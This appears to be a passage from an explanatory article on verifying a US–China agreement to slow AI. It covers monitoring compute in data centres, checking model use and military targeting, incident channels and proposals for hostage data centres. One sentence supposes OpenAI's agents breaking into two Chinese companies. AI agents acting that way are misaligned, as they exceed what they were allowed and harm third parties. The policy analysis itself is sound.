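Computing power is the easiest thing to verify, because most of it is in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in data centres that countries could declare to each other. Monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first, and then perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion centre. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones.

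This argument is more convincing for a slowdown than for a fixed limit. Suppose a secret project has a hundredth of the computing power that trained the best declared model, and the amount needed to train an equally good model falls threefold a year. The secret project could match that model in about four years, or in less than two if the amount fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of using AI has. By then, declared projects would have advanced under a slowdown but not under a fixed limit.

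Verifying what the computers are doing is much harder, because nobody can see it from outside. Only someone inside Anthropic can confirm that nobody used a new model for research in its first 14 days. To get the same assurance about DeepSeek, the United States would have to send its own evaluators into the company or trust Chinese ones. Either government might refuse to let foreign evaluators in, because they could take its companies' methods home.

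A limit based on perplexity would be easy to check for open-weight models, because anyone can run them on a chosen text. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, but outsiders can check them only after release. Outsiders cannot test models that a company keeps private, and American companies used private models to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

Bessent's military agreement may be the hardest to verify, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and armies will not show their command systems to a rival. Even when a person does make the decision, it may be little more than the quick approval that critics of Maven describe.

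The incident channel depends less on verification, because a government often has its own reasons to use it. If OpenAI's agents had broken into two Chinese companies in July, Beijing might have mistaken the break-ins for an American attack, and Washington would have wanted to explain quickly. But a government could still hide an accident that nobody else had noticed.

The blog Continuations points out that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either, and argues that even a coarse agreement would delay self-improving AI considerably, because such AI depends on adding huge amounts of computing capacity. The Cold War treaties worked partly because they limited things that satellites could count, and an agreement on data centres could do the same. Kokotajlo also proposes giving each side a way to undo the other's gains if the agreement collapsed. America might build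 its new data centres in Mongolia and China its new ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. It seems unlikely that either government will agree to this soon, since their written agreements so far provide only for talks.

*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that an American president will have to choose a policy during a crisis, without years to build an agency that understands verification. If so, engineers would need to develop the monitoring equipment before either government had decided to slow down, which is what the employees had asked for in July.
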